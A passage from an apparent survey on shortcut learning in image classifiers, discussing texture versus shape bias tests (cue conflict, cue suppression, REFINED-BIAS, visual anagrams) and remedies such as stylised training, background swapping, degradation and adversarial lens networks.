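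They also asked 22 people to name both cues in the conflict images. People got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%, so some of the 95.9% may reflect textures that people could not identify. Another complaint is that the test reduces the network's answers to 16 classes. If a network's first guess is rabbit, which is not on the list, and its second is cat, the test counts the answer as "cat". This inflates the number of recognised cues, but it makes little difference to ResNet-50's ratio, which is 22% with the short list and just under 20% with all 1,000 classes.

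### Preferring a cue and depending on it

Even a flawless conflict test would not show how much a classifier's accuracy depends on texture. Suppose a classifier gives 3 points to the class indicated by texture and 2 points to the class indicated by shape, then picks the class with the most points. It follows texture in every conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. Without texture, the 2 points from shape are still enough to select the correct class, so its accuracy does not depend on texture.

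The same classifier also stays accurate when shape is removed. Removing one cue at a time would suggest that it uses neither, because it can rely on whichever cue remains. Only removing both would show that it needs at least one.

The right measurement depends on the failure one wants to predict. The classifier that used chest drains to detect a collapsed lung must also work on untreated patients, who have no drain, so the relevant test is to remove the cue. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, which made the cue conflict with the true class. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds usually measures performance under conflict too, since the worst group tends to be birds in the wrong scene.

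A network can also change on both measures together. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), Kihara, Yasuki and Taki trained an image network partly to imitate one that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so mostly pick up edges. The imitating network's preference for shape rose in the conflict test, and its accuracy fell more steeply than an ordinary network's when they shuffled pieces of the image. They still describe the conflict result as a shift in preference, citing Burgert and colleagues, and treat the two tests as complementary.

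### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured dependence by cue suppression. They selected 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 classes, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and altered each in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape (the overall outline and the arrangement of large parts), they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
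- To disrupt local shape (the form of smaller parts), they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The score is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals, here in per cent:

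| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Swin | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

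The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 28% when fine shuffling disrupted local shape. People also lost the most accuracy from fine shuffling, but they kept 76%.

In a picture 224 pixels wide, the pieces of the 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and those of the 6 × 6 grid about 37. Shuffling leaves the inside of every piece intact, so a network that used only small patches of fur or metal would do nearly as well after either shuffle. ResNet-50 still performs well on the large pieces but fails on the small ones, which suggests that the "local shape" it needs is somewhere between 37 and 75 pixels across, perhaps a head or a wheel.

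Two details make the contrast less sharp. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine texture in place, so ResNet-50's 80% is its score with less texture, not with none. Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges, which the researchers tested separately by drawing them over unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% after shuffling, so the lines could account for about half of the loss. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, scored 91% with the lines alone and 35% after shuffling, so some of the gap between the two networks in the main test may come from ResNet-50's sensitivity to grid lines.

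The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so better training alone raised the score for disrupted local shape from 28% to 62%. The modern recipe trains for longer and erases rectangles from the training pictures or pastes in patches from other pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the erasing and pasting resemble their shuffling and may have prepared the network for it. Architecture or capacity may matter too, since EfficientNet also had a more elaborate training recipe and still scored 24%. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people on the test as a whole.

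Texture mattered more when the researchers used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, probably because many of those classes have similar shapes. In this test, a standard ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was disrupted. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, one of many dog breeds in ImageNet, was among the classes for which the network relied most on texture. The network still relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls.

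Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at a time to check whether one cue could make up for the loss of another. They used ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on smaller photograph collections. Accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and close to chance with only colour.

### Photographs, medical images and remote sensing

Burgert and colleagues then trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on other kinds of images. These datasets have different numbers of classes, so they rescaled the scores:

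relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

A score of 1 means the network kept all its accuracy, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. For example, guessing among four equally common classes gives 25% accuracy, so a fall from 85% to 55% gives a score of (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.5.

On five collections of everyday photographs, shuffling reduced performance the most, while smoothing the texture or removing the colour had little effect. On five collections of satellite and aerial images, shuffling reduced performance less than it did on the photographs, and smoothing reduced it much more. Their classes include farmland and residential areas, which have a characteristic pattern but no characteristic outline. Removing colour also reduced performance, probably because colour correlates with land cover.

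Results varied more on medical images. Removing colour lowered accuracy substantially on most collections, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing texture lowered accuracy moderately on tissue samples and blood cells, and slightly on skin and retina photographs. An average across medical imaging tasks therefore doesn't predict much about a particular task.

When the researchers suppressed texture or colour, remote-sensing networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less than those without pretraining. When the researchers disrupted shape, the pretrained networks lost up to 7% more.

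None of these results shows that a cue is a shortcut. Removing colour from images of tissue samples lowers the accuracy of a classifier that relies on colour, whether the colour reflects disease or only the stain a particular laboratory uses.

### Testing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the conflict test. It shows a network each cue separately. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 images per class. For a shape image, they isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edge, and rearranged them.

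Their score uses the network's full ranking of all 1,000 classes. If the correct class has rank rᵢ for image i, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

For three images with the correct class at ranks 1, 2 and 100, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.50. The researchers calculate and report one score for shape and one for texture. Dividing the shape score by the sum of the two gives a preference that can be compared with the old shape bias.

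In the study's two surveys, 66 people saw the new images and 22 saw the old conflict images. They named the shape correctly 99% of the time for the new images and 78% for the old ones, and the texture 87% of the time for the new images and 42% for the old ones. People also agreed much more about the texture of the new images, with a score of 0.80 against 0.29 for the old ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

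The standard ResNet-50 had a shape sensitivity of 0.563 and a texture sensitivity of 0.568, so it was almost equally sensitive to both on these images. On the old conflict images, the same network preferred texture 78% of the time. As a check, Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet-9, a CNN limited to patches 9 pixels wide. As expected, it scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture.

Separate scores also show that shape bias, being a ratio, can rise even when a network gets worse at recognising shape. One ResNet-50 had gone through strong adversarial training, in which each training image is altered slightly to raise the loss as much as possible. Its shape bias on the conflict images was 74%, against 22% for the standard network. But its shape sensitivity was lower than the standard network's, at 0.43, and so was its texture sensitivity, at 0.50. Reducing the numerical precision of networks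 also raised their shape bias while making them worse at recognising both cues.

Across 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, models more sensitive to shape tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy, as did models more sensitive to texture. Several modern training methods increased both sensitivities, which a shape-bias score cannot show.

Kim and colleagues also say that the suppression test does not fully account for low-level texture, which fits the finding that the filter leaves half of the texture behind. Their criticism that the test still relies on ratios is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues divide each score by the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so a higher score for one cue cannot come from a lower score for the other.

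Their main argument is experimental. They expected four families of training methods, including ones that randomise textures, to raise the preference for shape, and checked which tests showed this. REFINED-BIAS showed an increase for all four families, but the suppression test did not show the expected pattern. The argument assumes that the methods work as intended. If a method mostly teaches a network to ignore texture without making it better at using shape, a test that shows no gain in shape is correct. The result also depends on the choice of classes. With less distinctive classes, REFINED-BIAS no longer showed a significant effect for any of the four families.

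Images with a single cue also have a more basic limit. A network that recognises an hourglass from its contours *can* use shape, but this doesn't show whether it does so when the texture is also visible.

### What remains of the texture-bias claim

The original observation has held up: when a standard ResNet-50 names either the shape or the texture in a stylised conflict image, it names the texture nearly four times out of five. The broader claim that such networks recognise everyday objects mainly by texture has not held up, because ResNet-50 loses far more accuracy from shuffling small patches of an image than from smoothing its texture, even after allowing for the grid lines that shuffling adds. A strong texture preference is also not inherent to convolution, a point Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018.

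The disagreement is partly about terms. When a network responds to a small bottle in a crowd of bottles, Geirhos and colleagues count this as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would call it local shape. Both descriptions fit a network that works with parts of limited size and makes little use of how those parts are arranged.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested whether networks recognize objects by their overall shape. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, when rearranged. A network scores a point only if it names both objects. Both pictures use the same pieces, so ignoring texture cannot raise the score.

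With nine classes, guessing scores about 1%. ResNet-50 scored 17%, while the best networks scored nearly as high as people. Each piece was 64 pixels wide, roughly the size of the structures that ResNet-50 seemed to need in the shuffling test. BagNets, which see only small patches, scored between 1% and 6%, so the joins between pieces are not enough to identify the class. Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but hardly changed this score.

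Ordinary accuracy did not show the difference either. A vision transformer trained on labels and one trained on captions (SigLIP) had similar accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, but scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams. Across 86 networks, reliance on the object rather than the background correlated much more strongly with the anagram score (0.76) than with shape bias (0.32).

The evidence therefore best supports a narrower claim than the one in the 2018 title. CNNs with standard ImageNet training classify stylised images by texture when it conflicts with shape, and they rely much less than people do on the overall arrangement of parts. Dependence on texture is strong for satellite images, where it may be appropriate.

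### Where current models stand

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders trained only on labelled pictures can still favour texture when tested on a new set of small conflict images. It also reports a shift towards shape when text descriptions guide the training.

Vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions about pictures, tend to favour shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested models of that time on the original conflict images and found shape biases between 53% and 74% when the models chose from a list of classes. CLIP, whose encoder many of them used, had a shape bias of about 60%. Shape bias in these models also depends partly on the prompt. Rewording the question moved one model's shape bias between 49% and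 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two cues.

The silhouettes that defeated networks in 2018 are no longer hard. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on them, including closed models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and 34 were more accurate than people. (The 15 image encoders among the 45 had some help, since the researchers used other silhouettes to define the classes for them.)

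They also measured whether models fail on the same silhouettes as people, using *error consistency*:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often that would happen by chance given their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of images. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Only four of the 34 models were as consistent with people as people are with one another, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. So most models that now recognise objects from outline alone still make different mistakes from people.

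In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built seven other cue conflicts and tested the newest open models and people on the same images. None of the seven sets shape against texture, but two are close to it. One combines the *phase* of one image, which largely determines where its edges lie, with the *amplitude* of another, which records how much of each frequency it contains. Every model followed phase, as people did 97% of the time. The other combines coarse structure from one image with fine detail from another. People followed the coarse structure in 80% of cases, Qwen3.5-9B in 56% and Gemma-4-12B in 44%.

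Prompting a model to use a particular cue worked well in some conflicts and poorly in others. When an image had a conflicting word written across it, a prompt could make Gemma-4-12B follow the word 99% of the time, up from 7%. A prompt to use coarse structure raised its use of that cue only from 44% to 57%. Gavrikov and colleagues traced several such failures to the image encoder. The cue was hard to recover from the encoder's output, which is the only information the language model receives about the image.

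## Changing the training images so that the easy cue stops predicting the label

The most direct way to weaken a shortcut is to edit the training images so that the cue no longer predicts the class. The cue can remain in the images, as position does in the randomised star-and-moon pictures.

Let s be the semantic cue in an image, t the easy cue and y the label. If the editor draws t at random for each image, regardless of everything else in it, then

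p(y | s, t) = p(y | s)

Developers have changed the textures and backgrounds in training images so that these cues no longer predict the label. Once the semantic feature is known, such a cue adds no information about the label, so the classifier with the lowest possible loss ignores it. Developers have also tried blurring or otherwise degrading the images, but this is less reliable because a degraded cue may still predict the label.

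### How much the cue reveals

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how much a texture reveals about the label. Each image has one of K classes and one of K textures, and each texture belongs to a class. With probability p the texture matches the image's class, and otherwise it belongs to a random other class. The mutual information between label and texture, in bits, is

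I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

The first term is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the texture, and the other two subtract what remains afterwards. With 10 classes and a match rate of 0.75,

I = 3.32 − 0.31 − 1.29 = 1.72 bits

A texture that matches the label in 75% of images therefore provides about half of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class. At a match rate of 10%, which is chance, it provides none.

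The researchers blended such textures over the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They took seven fixed image representations (raw pixels and the outputs of six pretrained networks) and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. These are the average results:

| Match rate in training | Information (bits) | Accuracy at the training match rate | Conflict accuracy | Chose the texture's class in conflicts |
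|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 58% | 57% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 72% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 84% | 51% | 18% |
| 75% | 1.72 | 91% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 3.32 | 100% | 11% | 86% |
| 100%, degraded images | 3.32 | 84% | 6% | 77% |

A developer who looked only at ordinary test accuracy would choose the classifier that does second worst when texture and object conflict. Most of the harm occurs as the match rate rises from 75% to 100%. When the texture is wrong in a quarter of the images, the classifier can reduce some of the loss only by using the object. Almost none of that loss remains when the texture is always right, so even partial decorrelation helped a good deal here. The undegraded conditions ranked in the same order when the researchers made the textures fainter or stronger.

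### Replacing textures

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. They used a faster style transfer method than they had used for their cue-conflict images, partly so that training and testing would not depend on the same technique.

The fast method passes the photograph through a network and adjusts the responses of each pattern detector. If X is a detector's response at some position, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses across the photograph, the new response is

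X̂ = σ̂ · (X − μ)/σ + μ̂

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation for the painting. A decoder then turns the adjusted responses back into a picture. Positions where the detector responded strongly still stand out from the rest, so the outlines largely survive, while the overall statistics now come from the painting and have nothing to do with the class.

To check whether local texture was still enough to classify the images, the researchers trained BagNets on each set. A BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide had a top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class was among its first five guesses) of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% on stylised ones. A normal ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylised images. A BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide reached 48.9% on them, so stylisation had not removed all useful local information.

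The training that raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% also lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs, counting only its first guess, from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets together brought accuracy back up to 74.6%. Further training on ordinary photographs alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original network, though the additional training may explain part of that gain. The same network was also a better starting point for locating objects in pictures, scoring 75.1 on a standard detection test, compared with 70.7 for the original.

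Joint training also made the network more robust to image corruptions such as noise, fog and JPEG compression. On a benchmark of 15 corruptions, its error score fell from 76.7 to 69.3. The researchers credited the shape-based representation, reasoning that noise and snow distort texture more easily than shape.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation. If shape bias causes robustness, other ways of producing shape bias should also improve robustness. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using edge drawings, stylised images and combinations of the two. Every network except the ordinary one then had a second stage of training that mixed in normal photographs. The table shows how many of 100 conflict images each network classified by shape and how many by texture,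 along with its average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Training images | By shape | By texture | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

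Training on edge drawings produced four times as many shape answers as training on ordinary photographs, and slightly lower accuracy on corrupted images. The blended images gave the best accuracy with relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that shape bias is a by-product. Styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings.

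The ranking of the networks depends partly on the measure. By the usual shape-bias formula, networks trained on stylised photographs score highest, at 94%, while those trained on edge drawings score only 75%. The conclusion still holds, because training on the blended images gives the lowest shape bias of the five altered sets, 63%, and the best accuracy. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also treats the causal link only as a hypothesis.

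This objection is about noise, blur and similar image damage. It doesn't show that stylisation fails against a texture shortcut, where the texture is clear and is associated with the wrong class.

### Replacing backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and gave them new backgrounds. In one version each object got a background from a random class, and in another it stood on plain black. In a third, the classes had a fixed order and each object got a background from the next class. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on all of them (guessing gives 11%):

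| Trained on | Original photographs | Black background | Random background | Next class's background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86% | 63% | 54% | 49% |
| Black background | 55% | 84% | 36% | 33% |
| Random background | 73% | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| Next class's background | 52% | 60% | 53% | 78% |

The network trained on random backgrounds did about equally well whatever was behind the object. The network trained on black backgrounds scored only 36% on random ones, worse than the network with no special training, probably because it had never had to pick an object out of a scene. It seems better to keep the cue in the images but make it unrelated to the label than to remove it.

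The last row shows why the cue should be random instead of always misleading. A background that always comes from the next class predicts the label as well as one from the right class. The network evidently learned this relation, since its accuracy on the original photographs fell from 78% to 52%.

Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 13 percentage points. Part of the drop comes from losing a cue that helps on those photographs, and part may come from the cutting and pasting. When Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images of the same class, the ordinary network's accuracy still fell from 86% to 74%.

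They also trained a network on about four times as many unedited photographs, which improved its accuracy but did not make it independent of the background. It scored 96% on original photographs. On random backgrounds it scored 76%, better than the network trained on such backgrounds. But it scored 90% when the new background came from the right class, so it lost 14 points when the background became random, while the network trained on random backgrounds lost none.

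Swapping backgrounds is most useful when the training set has no exceptions to the shortcut. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) removed all 240 pictures of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from the 4,795 pictures in the Waterbirds training set. With standard training, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and scene where the classifier does worst) fell from 75% to 33%.

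Their method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing combinations. For 287 pictures, they labelled which squares of a coarse grid contained the bird. A second network learned from these labels to separate birds from backgrounds throughout the training set. An image generator filled the hole left by each bird, and the training program pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 92%. An earlier method that needs an exact outline of every bird reached 79%.

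The way the program chose the backgrounds made little difference. Drawing land and water equally often gave 92.2%, and drawing from all backgrounds at random gave 91.7%. In both cases the background is independent of the bird, as the method requires.

The gain varies with the task. On artificial images of four dog breeds, worst-group accuracy stayed at 89% in the easiest setting and rose from 51% to 64% in one of the hardest. CLIP, with no training on the task, reached 80% in that hard setting but only 32% on Waterbirds.

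### Blurring and other degradation

Blurring the training images may not make a classifier rely less on texture, even though texture is mostly fine detail. In the last row of Park and colleagues' table, degrading the images did not change how well the texture predicted the label, and conflict accuracy was 6%, compared with 11% for clear images. The degradation also seems to have damaged the semantic cue. When the researchers removed the textures from the test images, classifiers trained on degraded images named the object 13% of the time, compared with 36% for those trained on clear ones.

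Poor overall accuracy does not explain the result. One pretrained vision transformer reached 89% on matched tests whether it was trained on degraded images with a 100% match rate or on clear images with a 50% match rate. On conflict tests, it scored 3.7% when trained on the degraded images and 72.5% when trained on the clear ones.

Degradation can work if it removes more of the shortcut than of the semantic cue. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human sight from birth to age 25 in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. The first training images are blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and they become clearer as training goes on. To reduce contrast, the program splits each image into frequency components and deletes those with power below a threshold, which falls over time. The deleted components mostly carry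 texture, while the stronger ones that remain mostly carry the overall structure of the picture.

On 1.5 million photographs of everyday objects, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. The mildest version was slightly more accurate than standard training (65% against 63%). A version with a shape bias of 83% lost about four points of accuracy.

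Blur contributed little. In separate runs, blur alone raised shape bias only to 41%, while the contrast step alone raised it to 73% and the full programme to 85%. Shuffling the order of the stages produced a weaker shape bias, even though the network was trained on the same range of degraded images.

These scores come from the cue-conflict test, which has the weaknesses that Burgert, Kim and their colleagues describe. Lu and colleagues therefore also used pictures of scenes whose contents form a larger shape. Their most shape-biased network identified the shape in 36% of these pictures, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylised images. Stylised training apparently changed the network's relative reliance on each cue much more than its ability to recognise large shapes.

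A cruder way to degrade images is to shuffle their pixels. In *Extreme Image Transformations Facilitate Robust Latent Object Representations*, Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs in which each pixel had a set probability of being shuffled. At a probability of one half, accuracy under heavy noise rose from 7% to 48%, while accuracy under light noise fell from 75% to 73%. Shuffling every pixel reduced accuracy to about 3%. Since shuffled pixels resemble noise, the gain may come more from training on noise-like images than from better recognition of objects.

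### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained network on their own images, where the easy cue may predict the label again. Park and colleagues tested the effect of this fine-tuning. They trained a small CNN and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with textures that matched the class only 10% of the time. On average, the networks had a conflict accuracy of 0.305 and chose the texture's class in 6.8% of conflicts.

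The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on images whose textures strongly predicted the label. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), conflict accuracy was 4.7% and the networks chose the texture's class 82.7% of the time. After 48 epochs, they chose it every time.

Gradient starvation probably explains this. The loss does not reward a network for continuing to ignore a cue. These networks were also poor at recognising the objects, so the loss was still high on most images, and using the texture was a quick way to reduce it.

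A network that already recognises the object well might change more slowly, and some results on handwritten digits fit that idea. After one epoch of similar fine-tuning, a small CNN first trained with a 25% match rate still had 63% conflict accuracy, and a small attention-based network had 95%. These figures don't show how long the advantage would last.

Developers also need to keep the cue uninformative during fine-tuning. The most accurate network from the Stylized-ImageNet study may have lost much of its preference for shape, because its training ended with ordinary photographs, in which texture predicts the class again.

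### Ordinary augmentation and architecture

Most training programs already alter their images at random, for example by cropping or flipping them. This is called data augmentation, and it can strengthen or weaken a shortcut. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) measured the effect of each kind of change.

The standard training recipe crops a random region covering 8% to 100% of the image. A small crop of a cat may show only fur but keeps the label "cat", so across many crops texture is a more dependable cue than outline. Cropping only from the centre raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

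Random colour distortion raised shape bias to 25.8% with no loss of accuracy. Adding blur, noise, larger crops and longer training raised shape bias to 62.2% but lowered accuracy to 71.1%. Shape bias rose partly because the network got better at recognising shapes, not only because it got worse at recognising textures. It named the shape in 38% of all conflict images, up from 12%, and its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22% to 31%.

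The choice of network mattered less. A network that used attention, which weighs positions by their content, instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20%, compared with 23% for a similar CNN. SimCLR, which learns without labels, reached 37%, but a network trained on labels with the same augmentation reached 40%.

Even texture-biased networks compute a lot of information about shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, it identified the shape in 66% of conflict images. Mummadi and colleagues used stylised images to adjust only the scale and offset of an ordinary network's internal responses, and the number of conflict images it classified by shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. Changing the training images may therefore work partly by giving more weight to features the network already has.

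Augmentation can leave the background informative. Roder and Schweighofer trained on the version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the type of bird. When they added colour changes and two methods that mix pictures, mixup and CutMix, to standard training, worst-group accuracy fell from 33% to 16%. They suspect that the changes reinforced the reliance on backgrounds. This seems plausible because CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label according to area, so a patch of empty water still counts towards "waterbird".

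Changing a CNN's architecture can make it favour larger structures without new training images. Max-pooling keeps only the largest response in each small window. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) spaced out the positions that each window samples in a pretrained CNN, so that the window covers a wider area. They kept all the convolutional weights fixed and trained only the final layer on the new task.

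Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs and from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes, but fell from 54.5% to 53.6% on sketches. These are small changes on small datasets, and they don't show that the network depends less on a shortcut. The easy cue still predicts the label as well as before, so the final layer can still learn to use it.

### When the edit fails

Someone has to know which cue to change. Background swapping leaves any shortcut on the object itself in place, so the Whac-A-Mole problem remains.

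The edit can also add new cues. Xiao and colleagues tested their networks on images in which strips of background covered the object. The network trained on black backgrounds was right 23% of the time, about twice chance, apparently because the size of the covered area indicated the class. They chose not to fill holes with a learned image generator because it might put an insect into the gap in a picture of a flower.

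Roder and Schweighofer did use a generator to fill the holes, though the picture's average colour worked almost as well. Errors in finding the bird mattered more than the choice of fill. Including some background with the bird did little harm, but leaving out parts of the bird sharply reduced worst-group accuracy, probably because those parts stayed in the background and ended up behind birds of the other class.

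Training only on stylised images also made the network more sensitive to blur than an ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail, which may have taught the network to rely on sharp edges.

Weakening texture cues lowers accuracy when texture defines the class, as it does for many dog breeds. Wider max-pooling reduced accuracy on dog breeds from 71.5% to 58.7%, and a network trained on ImageNet with wider convolutions reached 45.0%. Randomising the coats in the training images would remove much of what a classifier needs to tell the breeds apart.

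Sawada and colleagues propose checking each dataset before using their method. They smooth away weak detail in each image while keeping strong edges, then measure how similar the result is to the original, where 1 means identical. Sketches score 0.999 and dog photographs 0.699. They recommend their method only for datasets that score above 0.8, which correctly excludes the dog photographs. But sketches and cartoon faces also pass, and the wider pooling lowered accuracy on both.

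## Training against an adversary that takes the easy cue away

Editing the training images works only if someone knows which cue to edit. Another approach automates the search by training the classifier alongside an *adversary*, a second process that changes the inputs in whatever way most raises the classifier's loss. If the classifier relies on a watermark, the adversary hides it because that raises the loss, and the classifier has to use something else.

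The two processes work on the same loss in opposite directions:

min over w of E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y; w) ]

As before, w, x and y are the weights, a picture and its label. E is the average over the training data. The adversary picks the change δ from Δ(x), the set of changes it may make to that picture. With no limit it could paint every picture grey and leave nothing to learn. With a very tight limit it can't reach the shortcut. The methods below differ mainly in what they permit:

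| Method | What the adversary changes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens network | The whole picture, using one network for all pictures | A penalty on squared pixel changes |
| Lens with a mask | A small region, which it can repaint completely | A penalty on the area it covers |
| Implicit feature modification | The network's internal description of the picture | A maximum distance |
| Adversarial training | Any pixels, with a new search for each picture | A maximum distance from the original picture |

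### A lens that hides shortcuts

Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, studied networks that learn without human labels. Such a network trains on a "pretext task", whose answers can be generated automatically from the pictures. In one of these tasks, a program rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the rotation. Researchers hope that the network will learn about objects by doing this, since telling whether a dog is upside down seems to require knowing what dogs look like. But if a photograph has a logo in the corner, the network can identify the rotation from the direction of the logo's text instead.

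The researchers placed a second network, the *lens*, in front of the main one to alter each picture slightly. The lens is a U-Net, which shrinks an image in steps to capture large-scale context and then enlarges it again, with direct connections between matching steps to preserve detail. It adds its output to the original picture, so it changes nothing when all its weights are zero. The lens has 3.9 million weights, about a sixth as many as the main network, a ResNet-50.

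The main network lowers the pretext loss on the altered pictures. The lens lowers a different sum:

L_lens = L_adv + λ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − lens(xᵢ)‖²

The first term comes in two versions. The "full" version, which works for any task, is the pretext loss with its sign reversed. The "least likely" version, which applies only to classification, is the loss the main network would have if the correct answer were the class to which it currently gives the lowest probability. Lowering this loss pushes the network's prediction towards that class. The second term is the reconstruction penalty, the sum of the squared pixel changes multiplied by λ.

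An example with invented numbers shows why the penalty leads the lens to erase small cues. A network that guesses uniformly among four equally common rotations has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Suppose a small arrow lets the network bring its loss close to 0, and erasing the arrow takes a squared pixel change of 2. With λ = 0.1, erasing it adds a penalty of 0.2 but raises the network's loss by about 1.39, so the lens erases it. Erasing the dog might take a squared change of 200, and the penalty of 20 would far exceed the increase in loss. The lens gains most by making the arrow uninformative. Turning every arrow by the same wrong angle would raise the loss only until the main network learned the new relation, as Xiao and colleagues' network did when every object came with the next class's background.

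All this assumes that cues that are easy to learn are also easy to remove. Minderer and colleagues tested this assumption by planting shortcuts in CIFAR-10. They trained the main network on the rotation task, froze it, and then trained a simple classifier on its output to name the objects. Without a planted shortcut, this classifier reached 81.8% accuracy. When the training pictures contained a small arrow that gave away the rotation, accuracy fell to 17.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Adding the lens raised it to 76.8%. The other shortcut was a slight shift between the colour channels, which imitates a camera defect and affects the whole picture. With this shortcut, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%.

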